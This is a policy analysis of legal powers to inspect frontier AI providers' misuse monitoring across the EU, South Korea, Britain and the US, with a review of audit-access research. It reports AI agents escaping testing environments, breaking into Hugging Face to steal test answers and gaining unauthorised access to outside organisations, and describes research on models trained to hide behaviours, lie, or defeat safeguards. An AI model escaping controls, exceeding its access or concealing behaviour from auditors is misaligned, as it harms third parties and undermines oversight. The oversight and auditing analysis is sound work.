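The AI Office's best-known requests concern incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

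Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can use its powers here, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to such work. A Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 supports the Commission slightly, since it mentions systemic risks that stem from a model's development, but it does not settle whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

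Downstream misuse does not raise this difficulty, because a provider cannot rely on the EU's testing exemption once its model is on sale there.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company.

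### Staff and tip-offs

The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its staff at 36 in late July. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A study by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

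Forty people can read safety frameworks and test a few models, but they could not review the decisions behind millions of account bans, and they would struggle to examine several providers' monitoring systems at once. The AI Office can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel to carry out evaluations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it.

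With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on other people to tell it where to look. It opened three channels in August:

- Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a suspected breach by a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. These include chatbots whose makers also developed the underlying model.
- People who work with AI providers can use the whistleblower tool to report possible violations securely.
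- Downstream customers that build AI systems on a model can report the model's provider.

In the invoice fraud, the app company could complain that the provider had withheld information it needed about the model. The supplier's client, who lost the money, would find it harder to complain because he may not know that the fraudster used AI. Even if he does, he cannot tell which company's model it was.

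An employee could use the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office that staff had flagged a valuable account and managers had decided to leave it open. Neither the provider's reports nor an outside test would show this, and an employee may be the only person willing to report it. The AI Office could then use Article 91 to request the records of that decision.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal group breaks into a European hospital's network and permanently destroys the systems that run it. The group used a coding tool that a customer had built on a closed provider's model. The provider has signed the Code, and its model is in the systemic-risk category. Investigators find signs that the group used the model, and the hospital tells the provider.

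The provider now has two days to send the AI Office a first report, because the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Office could then go further:

| What it could demand | Legal basis | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the incident | Article 55 and the Code | When the provider found out, how the model was involved and what the provider changed |
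| Usage policy, safety framework and results of cyberattack tests | Article 91 | Whether the provider had foreseen such an attack |
| Classifier flags, review notes and decisions about the account | Article 91 | Whether anyone noticed the attack and what they did |
| The attackers' requests and the model's answers | Probably Article 91, if the provider still has them | How much the model helped |
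| Access to the model and its safeguards | Article 92 | Whether the same requests would still succeed |

The attackers' conversations are the most sensitive item. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information necessary to assess the provider's compliance. It neither mentions nor excludes customers' logs, but logs from the attackers' sessions plausibly qualify, because without them the AI Office could not judge whether the provider had missed obvious warnings. A demand for everything the coding tool's customers had sent that month would be much harder to defend, because most of it would be unrelated to the attack and EU data protection law limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary. The press accounts of the requests so far describe questions about how companies monitor use, and none mentions a demand for conversations.

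The AI Office can obtain only what the provider still has. The provider may have deleted the logs if the break-in began months before anyone noticed, and under zero data retention it would never have stored them. If the logs are in the downstream customer's own cloud account, the AI Office cannot use Article 91 to get them from the customer, because it applies to the model's provider. The police might obtain them in a criminal investigation.

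Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires a provider to keep its customers' conversations in case the authorities want them later, but the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. A provider can therefore still have its own account of an incident after the logs needed to check it are gone.

In an evaluation under Article 92, experts could repeat the attackers' methods to see whether the model still helps, and compare its behaviour with and without safeguards. Unless the provider had kept the earlier version, the experts would be testing the current model, which the provider may have changed since the attack.

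The Commission would also find it difficult to use test cases to measure how much misuse the provider's monitoring misses. It can have logging switched off to keep its evaluation confidential, but then the monitoring team cannot detect patterns in the unlogged traffic. If logging stays on, the provider may recognise the evaluators. The provider will expect them either way, because the Commission must demand access in a formal decision addressed to the company. A realistic test would need ordinary-looking accounts that the provider's reviewers did not know about, and the procedural rules on access do not mention such accounts.

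All of these powers are for judging the provider. Regulators may find evidence about the attackers when they use them, but the police are still responsible for identifying and prosecuting the attackers.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest AI systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and added further conditions. A model could therefore be classed as a systemic risk in the EU without being subject to the equivalent duties in South Korea.

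Article 40 of the Korean Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate an AI company, but only if it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one. The ministry can then order the company to hand over material. It can also send officials to the company's premises to examine books and documents, which the Commission cannot do under Articles 91 and 92. Article 40 is much less detailed than the EU rules on technical access to a model. Inspecting an office in Seoul is of limited use if the provider keeps its records in California, although the Act requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea.

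The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said that during that time it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious harm to society. That might include the hospital attack, but almost certainly not the invoice fraud.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release. It is not a regulator and cannot legally demand a model or a document. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access by agreement. Its staff have plenty of technical expertise, and companies may show more to a tester that cannot fine them.

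The institute tests safeguards against misuse by trying to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, though the safeguards were improving. For requests about biological misuse, the testers needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. The institute obtained this direct evidence of how well providers' defences work without compelling providers to cooperate.

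Testing by agreement is weakest after something has gone wrong, when a company has the most reason to withhold its records. If the criminals had attacked a British hospital, the institute could have asked the provider for its logs and review notes, but the provider could have refused.

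## What can authorities inspect in the United States?

American authorities mostly learn about a closed provider's safeguards from what the company publishes, reports or agrees to show them. California already requires companies to publish information and report incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The federal government tests models before release under a voluntary framework that it has kept secret. It can also use several older powers to force a company to produce records, although Congress wrote none of them with AI misuse in mind. Bills that would require outside audits are still pending.

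### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure South Korea uses. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A very capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the Act. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions need to change.

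A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions on use, the results of risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months;
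- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and publish a shorter report with each model.

The Act also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which makes some voluntary safeguards enforceable. If a provider promises in its framework to screen requests for help with biological weapons, it breaks the law if it stops screening. But it can weaken the promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so a provider can leave out invoice fraud.

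Outsiders can compare a company's framework with what it publishes about each model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make this allegation from public documents, but judging whether the model lacked that autonomy would require the underlying test results.

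SB 53 does not give any official the power to inspect those results. A company may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years, but the Act includes no procedure for an official to request it. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped them. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the Act and could demand relevant records under the ordinary rules of litigation, but this would happen late, and only after something had made the Attorney General suspicious.

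Employees can give authorities reason to suspect a developer. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who sues need only show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

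These rules would do little for an employee who sees managers leave a fraudster's valuable account open. Ordinary fraud is not a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not forbid the managers' decision. California's general whistleblower law still applies, including to employees outside the safety team, but it mainly protects people who report that somebody has broken a law.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

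SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to provoke such behaviour does not count.

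Downstream misuse would normally have to qualify under the second heading, which has a high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

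A terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon could meet this definition. The hospital attack described in the previous section probably would not, however much damage it did, because the criminals directed the model themselves. The provider would have two days to report that attack under the EU's Code of Practice, but might never have to report it in California.

The law's first well-known test was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which involved no customer. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face said on 16 July that somebody had breached its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed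 that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Act's text supports him on the first three categories of reportable incident. Nobody was killed or injured, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the Act requires a report for loss of control only if it physically hurts someone.

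The fourth heading is easier to argue because it requires no injury. The agents had escaped their controls, and the test they were taking measured hacking skill, so OpenAI could not easily say it had designed the test to provoke deception. But the Act also requires that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself and that their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and breaking into another company's servers does not prove either.

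The legislature had narrowed the definition late in the process. Its amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, from September 2025. This spares companies from reporting every minor fault, but it also lets near misses go unreported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and none of the incidents triggered the law. The public learned the details of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the Act.

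### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply much the same rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law.

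The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and all four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have fallen outside New York's law as well. The two laws differ more in how the state receives and follows up information:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
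|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
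| Power to add reporting duties | No general power in the Act | The new office may add them by regulation |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act |

New York's shorter deadline matters less for misuse than it seems to, because so few cases of misuse qualify for reporting. The first report also doesn't have to contain much. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a company must provide the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it was using the model internally. California requires the same items. An official who reads the report will know that something happened but will have little with which to check the company's account.

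The new office's power to add duties could matter more. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would serve the Act's purposes, and the text mentions information about what happened after an incident. The office could plausibly ask how a company detects attempts to build biological weapons. A rule about routine fraud would be harder to justify because the Act is concerned with catastrophe.

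In the disclosure statement, a company gives the office the names of its owners and a contact. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement does not have to show that the model is safe, so the requirement is closer to a company register than a licence. New York has at least given the job to a department that has experience supervising firms and a way to pay for the staff.

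### A voluntary framework, kept secret

The federal government has relied on agreement with the companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

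The administration finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release it. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies because they know how the government will review a model and their rivals do not.

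A lawsuit has not made the government's AI testing framework public either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government may have good reasons to withhold some of them, such as test questions that would help an attacker or let a company prepare its model. Those reasons don't obviously apply to which models the government reviews, what it asks for, or what it does when a model performs badly. Without that information, neither Congress nor the public can judge whether a company in the review gave the government anything useful.

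Even a rigorous review under the framework would cover only part of what provider oversight needs. Before release, testers can find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack and how easily they can defeat its safeguards. But a model with no outside users yet has no customer logs, so testers cannot learn from it whether the provider notices misuse or bans the people responsible. The government would have to check that after release, or look at the provider's record with earlier models.

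### CAISSI and the White House

The government's main body for testing models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has relied on companies' cooperation for access since the Biden administration, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it.

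CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

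The same story says that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two anonymous former officials, but it fits an earlier account. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre.

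Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money, which it lacks. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre could still be pressured over its findings. Publishing its reports would offer some protection, because outside experts could challenge a weak or altered one. But CAISSI stopped publishing just as its independence came into question, so nobody outside can now check its work or the companies' claims about it.

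In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had also not said how it would monitor their compliance.

### Older powers to demand records

If a company refuses to cooperate, federal agencies must rely on laws written for other purposes. The Institute for Law and AI surveyed these laws in the memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which ranks eleven groups of powers by likely usefulness. It rates the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers as the most promising. It concludes that these powers could not provide a full system of oversight without new legislation.

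Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the closest of these to an inspection power. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for the purposes of the Act, and the president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 order on AI appears to have relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of attacks they staged on their own models. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, so continuous reporting was unusual. Some Republicans and industry groups argued that the Act was about production and did not allow restrictions. The memorandum argues that the legal case against Biden's order is dubious, but that overreach in peacetime is a real concern.

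Using section 705 to obtain misuse records would stretch it further. Commerce could argue that it needs to know how often foreign hackers use American models against defence suppliers, but it would have a much weaker case for asking about invoice fraud. The memorandum gives September 2025 as the Act's expiry date, so any use of section 705 now depends on a later renewal by Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions and file special reports without first accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, asking how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could ask a provider similar questions about fraud. If the FTC suspects a company of deceiving customers, for example by advertising monitoring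 that the company does not carry out, it can open an investigation and demand internal documents. The FTC is therefore probably the federal agency best placed to obtain a provider's records of ordinary misuse. But it can choose not to use these powers, and it also has to oversee the rest of the economy.

Criminal investigators can obtain more information about individual users. They can subpoena account details, but providers generally ask for a search warrant before handing over conversations. Investigators use these powers to build a case against a suspect. They might learn from the logs that the provider had ignored obvious warnings, but they would not be investigating to judge the provider.

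Suppose the hospital attack had happened in California. The authorities could try the following:

| Authority | Power | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident report under SB 53 | Probably nothing, since people directed the attack |
| California's Attorney General | Lawsuit under SB 53 | Whether a large provider followed its own framework, from records relevant to the case |
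| CAISSI | Agreement with the provider | Whatever the provider is willing to show |
| Commerce Department | Section 705, if Congress has renewed it | How the provider guards against such attacks; a demand for users' logs would be untested |
| FTC | Order for a special report, or an investigation | How the provider monitors use, and whether its public claims were true |
| Police and prosecutors | Subpoena or search warrant | Who held the account and what they asked the model, if the records still exist |

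No authority in the table has both a duty to supervise the provider's monitoring and a clear right to see its records. Investigators would probably start with the attackers and turn to the provider only if something in the logs looked wrong.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add independent audits. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), requirements would vary with the developer's size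 and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports, continuing assessments and audits.

Under this bill, independent auditors could check whether a company follows its own framework. SB 53 leaves that job to journalists, watchdogs and, after a lawsuit begins, the Attorney General. None of the measures the sponsors list would itself give anyone the power to block a model. Like SB 53, the bill focuses on catastrophic risk.

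The bill could also displace the state laws. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether federal audits would justify losing the state laws depends on what auditors may see. Audits would be more useful than California's brief incident reports if auditors had access to internal records, but would add little to those reports if they covered only published documents.

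The Hugging Face attack has already influenced the debate. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). AI legislation in general has moved slowly. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Writing the centre into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from directing its staff.

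Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed another bill in September. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require the evaluators who examine models to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

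Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from an arbitrary or political order, a reasonable worry when the White House is bringing the government's testers closer to it. The government would also have to present evidence, most of which would be in the provider's own test results and usage records. Officials who could not inspect these in advance would struggle to prove that a danger was imminent before it caused harm.

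## How much access does an audit need?

In an audit of the kind the FRONTIER Act would require, an outside auditor checks a provider's models, records or practices against the provider's own claims or a standard. Researchers have mostly studied the access auditors need to find dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour in a model. That research is only partly useful for judging whether a provider catches misuse, which also requires access to the provider's logs and the records of its decisions.

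### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors send a model any input they like and study the output.
- Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets auditors train it further to see what it can be made to do.
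- Outside-the-box access covers what the company knows about the model, including documents, code, training data, internal test results and details of how it runs the service.

Usage logs and interviews with staff fit best under outside-the-box access, although most of the paper's examples concern how a company developed its model.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate part of access. They found that outside evaluators often get days with a model when they need weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough to evaluate a minor update, while evaluating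 a model with a large jump in ability might require white-box access and comprehensive internal information.

Companies have sometimes given auditors more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they monitored AI inside the company. The exercise covered AI agents that the companies used themselves, so it did not test how well they police their customers.

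When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked mainly with black-box access. The paper argues that this is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones might cause trouble. If they find no failures, it may only be because they tried the wrong inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

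The paper's point about providers' filters matters more for misuse. Black-box auditors cannot study these filters separately from the model. If a request for malware fails, they don't know whether a classifier blocked it or the model refused, so they cannot tell how much protection would remain if an attacker got past one of them.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. This access gives auditors concrete evidence about the system they are examining, works with any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They leave open the question of when an audit needs deeper access.

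### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho have since tried to answer that question by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They start from the observation that access is only one of an auditor's resources. An auditor who isn't allowed to look inside a model might still manage with more queries, or with more computing power to analyse the answers.

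The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to simulate the auditor. They varied three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries), and computing power (the size of the probe). At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores behind that answer, and the highest added some of the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation. The researchers ran every combination 64 times. When two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

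| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulation, where the developer passes off the model's response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
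| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For the fairness gap, data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs already has the necessary information.

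Detecting manipulation, by contrast, took more than the final prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. A dishonest developer can easily return a plausible wrong answer, but would find it harder to fake all the steps that lead to it. Even with full access, though, the average was only about 0.69, so detection was still unreliable.

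That task is relevant to provider oversight because a provider could send auditors doctored answers. In the experiment, extra queries would not have exposed doctored answers unless the auditor could also see more than the final prediction.

Access also mattered most for detecting lies. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the average score, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90 from 3,000 conversations. With one, they averaged 0.92 from 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

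The scores behind the averages differ widely between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gave auditors enough access for Gemma might not give them enough for Mistral.

The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. The researchers trained them on lies the model had been instructed to tell, then tested them on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something after the user stated a harmful purpose. With all the access and data available, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind of lie, a model under similar pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, and for two of the models, the probes detected these lies no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the lies they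 were trained on.

The fairness and manipulation tasks used classifiers with five inputs and three small hidden layers, trained on artificial data. Their results are not estimates for a commercial language model, which is vastly larger and produces text instead of a yes or no. The lie detection task did use real language models, but mostly tested one narrow kind of lie from a benchmark. A better-designed probe might also get more out of the same resources. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that the access an audit needs depends on the question it has to answer. They did not vary access to documents or logs.

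### Finding hidden behaviour

Another way to study access is an auditing game, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and ask teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which a team that could study the model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only use the API did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The result favours deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. It also does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, and the data alone might have revealed the objective.

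Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent instead of the human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat.

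A black-box tool helped most, raising success to 58.0%. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with ordinary chat.

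The agent often had the right evidence but could not use it. For example, a white-box tool detected signs of competitive programming inside a model that cheated on programming tests, and the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code.

These results weaken the case that auditors should always have white-box access, but do not settle it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The black-box access here also went beyond what most customers get, since a provider would have to let auditors bypass the normal chat format. A law that gave auditors only ordinary customer access might rule out the tools that worked best.

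### Four levels of assurance

Different audits need different amounts of access, so readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditors saw and what they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What auditors can use | What they assume | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
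| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system through an API, with safety classifiers switched on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | They found no glaring problems in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; grey-box access; decision records, past incidents and safety documents; interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | In the areas they examined, the company does what its policies require |
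| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has probably not hidden a serious problem |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | Even a determined attempt to deceive them would probably have failed |

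An AAL-1 audit could report that testers spent three weeks trying to get help with novel cyberattacks and failed. It probably wouldn't reveal that managers had left a fraudster's valuable account open. An AAL-2 audit might reveal this, if the account was in the sample and the record was accurate. If managers had deleted the record, auditors would probably need AAL-3 powers to find out.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and the protection of trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but hoped they would be by early and late 2027 respectively if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By comparison, Goyal and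 colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days and could not query the main model involved.

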